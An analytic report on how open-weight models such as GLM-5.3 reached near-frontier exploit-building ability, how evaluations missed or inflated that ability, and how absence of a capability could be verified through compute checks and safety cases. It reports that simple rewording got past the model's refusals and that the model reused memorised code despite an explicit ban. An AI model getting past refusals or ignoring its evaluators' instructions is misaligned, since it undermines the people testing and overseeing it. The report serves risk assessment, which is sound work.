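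By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Open-weight models seemed far behind. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, had access to Mythos through Glasswing. He told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspicion into a verified exploit at scale, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that."

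Dennison's statement fitted the available evidence. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and CAISI had placed its cyber capabilities near those of Opus 4.6, a model from February. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had many of the component skills, including custom exploit development, but did best on short, bounded tasks. Later in July, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of its 41 samples.

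Others thought the question would soon be out of date. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SC Media that frontier capabilities appear in open-weight models "in a few weeks". A Lawfare article argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desktop computer. Dennison himself said that open-weight models were closing the gap fast.

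His denial was accurate for the models people could download in July, but within two months it was clear that defenders did not have plenty of time.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it would have no control over how people modified or used the model. It released them at the end of August.

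The delay after Mythos Preview was within the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured for earlier models, and shorter than Anthropic had forecast for its competitors. One release does not refute a forecast about "many" companies, but a planner who had treated six months as the minimum would have had less time than expected.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register to use their most capable cyber models. The two-week restriction gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model, but little time to repair widely used software. New safeguards could not last long after the release either. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers had published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of the launch.

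Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training, because the two models share the same base. In it, Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model on practice security tasks, according to Axios, so it was presumably surprised by the size of the gain.

The gain was much larger for building exploits than for finding flaws. On CyberGym, the nearly saturated test of flaw-finding, Z.ai reports a rise from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 within a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. An evaluator who followed only CyberGym would have missed the threefold increase on ExploitGym.

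The shared base model also affects what evaluators could have claimed about GLM-5.2. If an outsider could have repeated Z.ai's training on GLM-5.2's published weights, people could have obtained the capability from those weights in July. No amount of testing the model as published would have revealed this. Few outsiders have Z.ai's data, methods and computing power, so most users still could not have obtained the capability. But any claim that GLM-5.2 lacked it needed to specify how much retraining the claim allowed for.

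### How the new model compared with Mythos Preview

On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It put the model about four months behind the American frontier across its cyber benchmarks. As Kumari points out, that frontier included models that only vetted users could access. For an attacker without access to those models, GLM-5.3 was less than four months behind the best system they could use.

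Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 per cent). If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3. The test therefore gives little reason to rank one model above the other, though it does not prove that they are equal.

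It does distinguish GLM-5.3 from earlier open-weight models. A model with a 12 per cent success rate would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing 41 times in a row, so Kimi K3's failures in July probably reflected a real difference in ability under those test conditions.

Anthropic's internal benchmark requires a different kind of exploit, one that takes control of what a program does next. On 100 randomly selected tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview scored 6 per cent, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. With so few successes, GLM-5.3 would get all four about 6 per cent of the time even if GLM-5.2 were equally able, so the ExploitBench results are better evidence of an advance.

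Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took about a day, with less than an hour of supervision by a researcher. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. These security researchers knew which targets to choose and how to judge the output, so a novice would probably need more time or fail.

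*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar trial in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

### Whose word to take

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has asked governments to test models like GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing and that closed developers are losing customers to cheaper open models, but it calls a commercial motive speculation. Anthropic also ran the comparison with its own model and chose which sessions to describe. Z.ai's figures are not fully conclusive either, because a developer gains from a reputation for capable models. The best support comes from two testers that sell neither model. CAISI's findings broadly matched Anthropic's, and a Japanese government institute later reached a score similar to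 Z.ai's on ExploitBench.

Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. But the 100 per cent result came from a copy with altered weights, and nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. That result reflects the decision to publish the weights more than the quality of Z.ai's safety training. The 64 per cent result is a fairer criticism, since that method changed only the wording of the request. Irregular also found that the officially released version of GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

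The cost of private hardware is an obstacle mainly for people who need secrecy and have little money. Tom's Hardware argues that cost will keep the full model away from ordinary criminals, estimating that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes that the chips generate a single stream of text at 100 tokens a second. Servers usually handle many requests at once, which makes each token much cheaper. Users can also pay a company to run the model, although that company can see the requests and close the account.

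### A first test that missed the capability

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, came close to recording a false negative. On 2 October it reported that, at the time of its evaluation, advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. By the time the report came out, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about five weeks.

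The institute then tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute had expected GLM-5.3 to score higher than its predecessor.

The run records showed that GLM-5.3 did not call the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so even a working exploit would have earned nothing in those tasks. The institute changed three harness settings that control how the model's reasoning carries over from one step to the next, and ran both models again. Every task then received a score, and the average rose to 8.34 for GLM-5.3 but only to 3.37 for GLM-5.2.

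The table compares four published scores for the same weights on the same benchmark:

| Test of GLM-5.3 | How it counted attempts | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run | One attempt per task | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, new settings | One attempt per task | 8.34 |
| Z.ai | Combined results of three attempts | 8.70 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts | About 9.8 |

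The last three are close, and the difference in attempts could account for much of the remaining gap. The first shows the effect of a fault in the set-up that no number of extra runs would have corrected. The fault lowered GLM-5.3's score by almost 8 points and GLM-5.2's by about half a point, so nobody could have estimated its effect on one model from its effect on the other. The institute changed all three settings at once and could not tell how much each contributed.

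The low score stood out because an older model had done better and other organisations had already reported strong results. A score of 0.61 from an unfamiliar model with no predecessor might simply have suggested that the model was weak.

With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest level on 8 tasks, compared with 1 for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of those 8. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

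The institute cautioned against treating a low score as proof that a capability is absent, and against overinterpreting the successes. The benchmark runs V8 without the other defences of a complete browser, so an exploit that works there may not get past those defences on a real computer. Because the flaws are public, GLM-5.3 may also have seen analyses, fixes or exploits for them during training.

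### When a score is too high

In October, Irregular published evidence that this last problem is more than theoretical. It first ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Leading closed models did much better. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions a score of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios differed, so these results are only roughly comparable.

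The evidence about memory comes from a separate test by Irregular, which used flaws planted in open-source programs. Recalled code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can look for the changed lines. An attacker searching real software for an unknown flaw has no clean version to compare it with, so a high score on planted flaws can overstate how well the model would find real ones.

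The size of the overstatement is unclear. Help Net Security explains that the recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached. The reviewers identified use of recalled code in about 80 of every 100 successes, but the number that would have failed without it could be anywhere from none to all 80. The 80 per cent figure also does not apply to the three completed attack scenarios, because Irregular measured it on a different task.

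In further tests, Irregular explicitly banned GLM-5.3 from reproducing memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached the right answers. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this either, because the model has already learned the code. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new programs and keeping them private, which takes more work than adapting public ones.

The Japanese institute's score of 8.34 may understate what an attacker could achieve with more attempts and a better harness. It may also overstate how often GLM-5.3 could exploit a flaw that nobody has written about. The exploits in that test did run, so the model can produce working exploits for those particular flaws. The evidence that it can go beyond memorised examples comes mainly from sessions like Anthropic's, where the flaws were new. Those sessions are few, and they show that the model can succeed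 but not how often.

### Whether capability meant harm

In April, several people expected the release of a model like this to do serious damage. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, collected some of their statements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would have unknown exploits for almost all software. Chmura expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws over the following months, with a risk of large-scale disruption to essential services.

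Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the danger had come earlier. In Saxe's view, no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI agent could transform that economy by helping with many ordinary steps, even if it wasn't exceptional at any of them. If so, exploit-building was the wrong capability to watch, and evidence that public models lacked it should not have reassured anyone.

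Lambert disagreed with the more alarming forecasts. In a post in the weeks before the October disclosures, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that, more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that existing trends would have accelerated without a sudden change in the level of risk.

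Timing weakens the argument. By the end of August, Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, and other defenders had had time to prepare. Defenders would have had neither advantage in April. A quiet September therefore fits both the view that an open Mythos would always have been manageable and the view that the restricted period prevented the worst harm. A month is also a short time to look for harm, because victims may discover an intrusion late and attackers have little reason to disclose which model they used.

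A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". It included PHP2Shell and a vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for developing software. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier claim but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the people who had warned of a period of instability.

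The October events don't settle the dispute. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, but that person may be a defender about to fix it. Closed models could find flaws too, so a rise in disclosures alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered many thefts long before these models existed. When an attacker runs a model privately, the model's developer has no record linking it to the attack.

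Attackers had started using open-source AI before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Discussing Epoch AI's Firefox trial, Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to set up the malicious page and get people to visit it. These steps limit the harm from any one exploit, but criminals were already luring people to malicious pages before AI could write exploits. Whether they limit the total harm depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws.

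The two sides partly disagree about what would count as a disaster. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. At the end of October, he thought the disruption had stayed within organisations that run large digital products, but accepted that this could change.

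## Checking that nobody has built it

Japan's AI Safety Institute based its early-October conclusion about open-weight models on tests of only one, GLM-5.2. A claim about open-weight models in general requires a search of everything published, and a claim that nobody anywhere has a capability requires a much wider search because some builders keep their systems secret.

### What a fruitless search shows

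Let q be the probability, before the search, that someone has the capability. Let S be the search sensitivity, the probability that the search would find it if it were there. A search can come back empty because nobody has the capability, which has probability 1 − q, or because someone has it and the search missed it, which has probability q(1 − S). These add up to 1 − qS, so after a fruitless search:

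probability of absence = (1 − q) / (1 − qS)

| Probability of presence before the search (q) | Search sensitivity (S) | Probability of absence after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 30% | 60% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 58.8% |

In the last row, the search raised the probability of absence by less than nine points. To make absence 95 per cent likely, a search needs a sensitivity of about 95 per cent when q is 50 per cent, but only 53 per cent when q is 10 per cent. Finding nothing therefore means little without estimates of both q and the search's sensitivity.

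The formula assumes that the search produces no false positives. Vets usually make the same assumption because they follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). AI evaluators can similarly rerun a reported success.

Public components raise q and lower S. Suppose each group that could build a dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance of having done so, independently of the others. With 20 such groups, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 18 per cent. If a published model and harness increase the number of groups to 200, that chance rises to 87 per cent.

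S falls because people who adapt a downloaded model leave fewer traces than a company that trains its own. Suppose a search would find 90 per cent of the systems that people publish or sell, but none of those they keep private. If two-thirds of the likely builders would keep their systems private, S is only 30 per cent.

A capability is easier to notice when many groups have it. If ten groups have it and a search has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, the search will find at least one 65 per cent of the time. But a government usually wants to know about the first group, and a warning that comes only once ten groups have the capability is late.

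Searching again helps only if the new search looks somewhere else. Four independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 30 per cent, would together have a sensitivity of 76 per cent, which would raise the figure in the last row of the table from 59 to 81 per cent. Four searches of the same public repositories would leave it close to 59 per cent.

### Freedom from disease

Animal-health authorities face this problem whenever a country wants to sell its cattle as free from an infection. Meletis and colleagues point out that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, which is impossible. Authorities instead choose a *design prevalence*, a low level of infection that they assume the disease would reach if it were present. They then calculate the probability that their surveillance would have found at least one case at that level.

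The OIE's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2011), which sets international standards, calls this probability "confidence". The word refers to S, but is easily misread as the probability that the country is free. If the country was 90 per cent likely to be infected before the survey, a clean survey with 95 per cent confidence would still leave a 31 per cent chance that it is infected.

A country keeps its official status as free of bovine brucellosis, a bacterial disease of cattle, if it can show that at least 99.8 per cent of its herds are free of the disease. If the test is accurate and the population is large, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes a sample of about 1,500 herds, all clean, by the arithmetic that bounds a success rate after repeated failures. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* used prevalences below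 the permitted 0.2 per cent of herds, down to 0.02 per cent, to leave a safety margin. At 0.02 per cent, the sample would have to be about ten times as large.

The choice of design prevalence can change the result greatly. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* estimated the chance that surveillance of 109 Swedish deer farms would have detected this fatal brain disease if three of the farms were infected. The chance was 43 per cent if the disease affected 5 per cent of the deer on an infected farm, but only 13 per cent if it affected 1 per cent.

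Confidence in absence also declines with time. Vets can combine evidence from several years, but they reduce their confidence to allow for the chance that the disease has arrived since the last survey. If the probability of absence is 85 per cent after one search, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a new arrival before the next, it falls to about 77 per cent.

Scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period, and vets cannot test for it in a living animal. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, the European Union responded in 2013 by replacing the status "free of classical scrapie" with "negligible risk". People who have only weak tests for an AI capability could likewise claim negligible risk instead of absence.

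The veterinary method depends on authorities knowing roughly how many herds there are and being able to sample them. The closest equivalent in AI is a public repository such as Hugging Face, where evaluators could list the models and test some of them. They would need a much stricter standard than the one for brucellosis, because a rule that tolerated 0.2 per cent would allow 400 out of 200,000 models to have the dangerous capability, and one may be enough to cause harm.

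Random sampling would also waste effort, because a frontier-class capability is most likely to appear in the few strongest models and in versions derived from them. Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating surveillance where infection is most likely. The same approach would work for published models but not for private copies, because nobody has a list of private copies to sample from.

### Nuclear safeguards

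Nuclear inspectors have spent decades looking for things governments would prefer to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes between the *correctness* of a state's declaration and its *completeness*. A declaration is correct if the nuclear material it lists is where the state says it is, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Those checks could not reveal a programme that the declaration omitted, and after the war inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear-weapons programme. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American national laboratory, traces the later reform of inspections to Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

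South Africa was more cooperative. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement in September. Four days later, the IAEA's member states called for a check that South Africa's inventory was complete. *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), the Chinese version of an article in the agency's bulletin, reports that verifying correctness alone took months. Inspectors compared the declaration with operating and accounting records from the time, and they needed the government's help to enter closed plants and consult old files.

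In March 1993, about 16 months after the first inspections, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built a small nuclear deterrent and then destroyed it. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its inspection team and widened the team's task to cover the former programme. Because nuclear material leaves a physical trail, the inspectors could compare what the plants had produced with what the government presented.

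The reform that followed these cases was the *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) calls it indispensable for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. When the IAEA is satisfied on both correctness and completeness, it draws the *broader conclusion* that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion rests on a more modest finding, which an IAEA (2025) report words as "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities".

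For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63 with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It did not draw the conclusion for Ukraine, where the war prevents inspectors from verifying some declared material, although it found nothing there suggesting a proliferation concern. It draws no conclusion at all for states that still have an outdated protocol for small quantities of material. The practice is useful because the conclusion lapses when inspectors lose access, even if nobody has found anything wrong.

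Iran shows the limits of IAEA inspections. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In May 2025, Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) described the agency's conclusion that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The agency took about two decades to reach this firm finding. Inspectors can also lose track of material they already know about. By June 2026, the IAEA (2026) had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year.

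Nuclear safeguards depend on a scarce material that takes industrial plants to make. Inspectors can account for a kilogram of enriched uranium because it is in one place at a time. Model weights can be copied onto ordinary storage devices without removing the original, so even a correct inventory of a company's weights would provide no evidence about copies elsewhere.

Advanced chips are a better equivalent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty therefore try to account for computing power.

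### Six layers of checks on computing

The most detailed plan of this kind is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed. It covers activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and it assumes that a state may be determined to cheat. To be confident that the state is complying, an inspector has to establish four things:

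- The state's declared AI work took place as described.
- The declared models, data and code meet the agreed rules, such as passing a test for dangerous capabilities.
- The known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- The state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The first two are questions of correctness and the last two of completeness. A rational cheat will choose the kind of violation least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 20 per cent of the fourth, the system's overall sensitivity is about 20 per cent.

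Baker and colleagues propose six *layers*, each meant to cover all four tasks independently of the others. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 87.5 per cent of violations, provided that no single trick defeated all three.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, could ensure that the chip signs a record of the code and data behind each result. A stronger version would lock a chip unless it received regular permission to work, making even a hidden cluster useless. A state could evade this layer by breaking the chips' security. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in hardware they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at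 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The second layer is network taps, separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. They cannot do this with encrypted traffic unless the state shares the key. Recording all communication between chips would require new hardware, and taps placed further from the chips capture less of the traffic.

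The third layer uses sensors to measure things such as electrical power. A data centre that uses far more electricity than its declared work needs may also be doing undeclared work. Trusted computers would also repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training to check that the results roughly match. A cheat might fabricate results that pass this check, or keep the undeclared work small enough to fall within the measurement error.

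Sensors and taps at known sites cannot reveal a hidden site. To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before the checks began would be harder to trace, although inspectors might still locate many of them.

The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations, interviews may expose inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors, and national intelligence agencies look for evidence without the state's cooperation. These methods work best against large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 per cent, compared with 5 per cent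 for a team of five. A state can therefore evade these layers by using a small group that it trusts and watches, and this will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Staff may also lie successfully in interviews, and other countries may find it hard to check an intelligence agency's claims.

Baker and colleagues think six working layers are possible, but they expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but it is unclear how reliable they would be.

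Some newer research deals with the easier parts of the problem, such as checking known sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors capture all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and store a timestamped hash of it, a short code calculated from the data. If the inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the stored codes. This could provide strong evidence that a known site is doing no undeclared work, but the paper does not cover undeclared chips or data centres. Better checks on known sites add little to overall sensitivity if hidden sites remain the weakest point.

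### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how well inspectors could find hidden data centres of different sizes. They measured size in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
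| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

They conclude that inspectors could still find most sites of 10,000 H100 equivalents, mainly with satellites, if nobody was trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Electricity records also work poorly for small sites, because a site that uses 0.1 MW looks like any of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

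The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on one experiment with public data, in which Josh Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, though four is a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Detection would be harder if a state hid its sites, and the pair could not rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

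Some have suggested that states could hide data centres under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues note that a state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies another chance to discover the project.

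Sales records can help where satellites cannot. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a single hidden cluster, but it does little to rule out small systems, since a million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers.

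### Why published weights escape these checks

Training a frontier model from scratch needs a large cluster, many staff and months of work, so a search for a secret training run has a reasonable chance of success. Someone who downloads a published model avoids most of this, because the developer has already trained it.

Two thousand chips running for two months, about the smallest project that Baker and colleagues' definition covers, would use 2.9 million chip-hours. Generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 would take less than a thousandth of that, about 2,200 chip-hours, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, which was probably too high. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale use of frontier models from their plan, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing, but they acknowledge that harm may not require large-scale use.

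They suggest that on-chip features and network taps might be able to control even small-scale use of a frontier model. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could unlock them. This could work for a model that has never left those chips, but not for weights that anyone can already download.

A lower threshold would help only a little. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s. Eight H100s would fall below that limit. Eight of the newest chips might reach it, but inspectors would have no reliable way to find such a small cluster if its owner did not declare it.

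The proposed treaty would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a group with eight chips could train continuously for about a year before reaching that limit. Many useful changes to a model require far fewer operations.

### Whether large-scale use would still be visible

Defenders of computing checks can reply that the most serious misuse would be large-scale. A state that wanted thousands of AI agents working around the clock would need many chips, wherever the weights came from. Training each new generation of open-weight models also usually requires a large cluster, so inspectors could give warning of new models even if they cannot control the ones people already have.

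The point about training is the stronger one, but a dangerous capability can come from further training of an existing base model, as with GLM-5.3. Checks designed to find training runs from scratch might miss it.

Large-scale use is less visible than the reply suggests. A thousand H100s would fill 125 eight-chip servers, each able to handle many requests at once. Together the servers would use about 1 MW, well below the level at which satellites reliably find a site. An attacker could also spread them over several buildings. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and chip tracking might still expose a scattered network of AI chips, but checks on AI chips would fail against thousands of networked consumer devices.

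Rented computing is easier to watch. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as sellers or partners to catch people trying to acquire unmonitored chips. These measures could obstruct a criminal group, but according to the proposal, stings would probably not work against a state.

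Checks on computing weaken over time because chips improve and new methods need less computing for the same result. Baker and colleagues consider it "likely unviable" to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the newest systems, so that defenders can understand and use a capability before it spreads.

If public weights already provide a capability, q is 1 and the probability of absence is zero, however good the search. If no public model is known to have the capability, it helps to estimate q and S separately for each way of obtaining it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has obtained it through a large secret training run and a 20 per cent chance that someone has obtained it by modifying public weights, and that these possibilities are mutually exclusive. If a search that would find 80 per cent of the large runs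 but only 10 per cent of the modified models finds nothing, the probability of absence rises from 70 to 78 per cent. Modified public weights account for nine-tenths of the remaining probability that someone has the capability.

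## How developers decide when they cannot rule a capability out

A developer usually has to decide within weeks whether to release its own model, but it does not have to search for hidden systems elsewhere. In the early years of frontier models, most developers justified release by arguing that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is an *inability argument*, a structured case that a system could not cause a stated harm even without safeguards.

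An inability argument is one kind of *safety case*, which sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers update a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

### The premises of an inability argument

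Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into six premises:

1. A red team has identified the strategies that users, or the AI system itself, could follow to cause the harm.
2. A system that fails the red team's proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out what the system can do.
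5. The system will go on failing the tasks during deployment, as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is roughly as good as users and the AI system at finding harmful strategies.

The argument works only if all six premises are true. If a developer is 95 per cent confident in each, and the premises are independent, it can be only 74 per cent confident that all six are true (0.95^6). If any premise is false, the developer loses its reason for calling the model safe, although the model may still be safe.

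*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what such an argument looks like for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. Its example risk is that the model could help a technical person who is not a security expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The paper recommends testing the easiest routes to harm, because a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous on harder ones.

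The developer then runs two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. To pass, the model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. The developer also needs evidence that the exercises predict success against real targets and that the testers elicited enough of the model's capability.

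Goemans and colleagues list *defeaters* alongside the claims. These are specific ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, or a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have not seen. Listing defeaters does not answer them, but it helps critics see where the argument is weakest.

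### What public components do to the premises

Public components most weaken the assumptions that the tests cover the routes to harm, that the testers can do what outsiders can, and that nothing improves during deployment.

The problem of covering every route is easiest to see in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Apollo Research. The paper is about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, but its account of testing also applies to misuse. The evaluator draws a graph of the capabilities that a harmful act would require, designs tasks for each one, estimates the chance that the model can do them, and combines the results. The graph has to include every relevant capability, and the tasks have to cover the whole graph. Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for ensuring that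 a graph is complete.

Even a complete graph can mislead an evaluator who assumes that one model must supply every capability in it. Suppose an attack has three independent stages, and a model succeeds at two of them 80 per cent of the time and at the third 5 per cent of the time. The model completes the attack in about 3 per cent of attempts. If an outsider passes the third stage to another public model that succeeds at it 80 per cent of the time, the combined system completes the attack in about 51 per cent of attempts, even though the evaluator was right about the original model's weakness at that stage.

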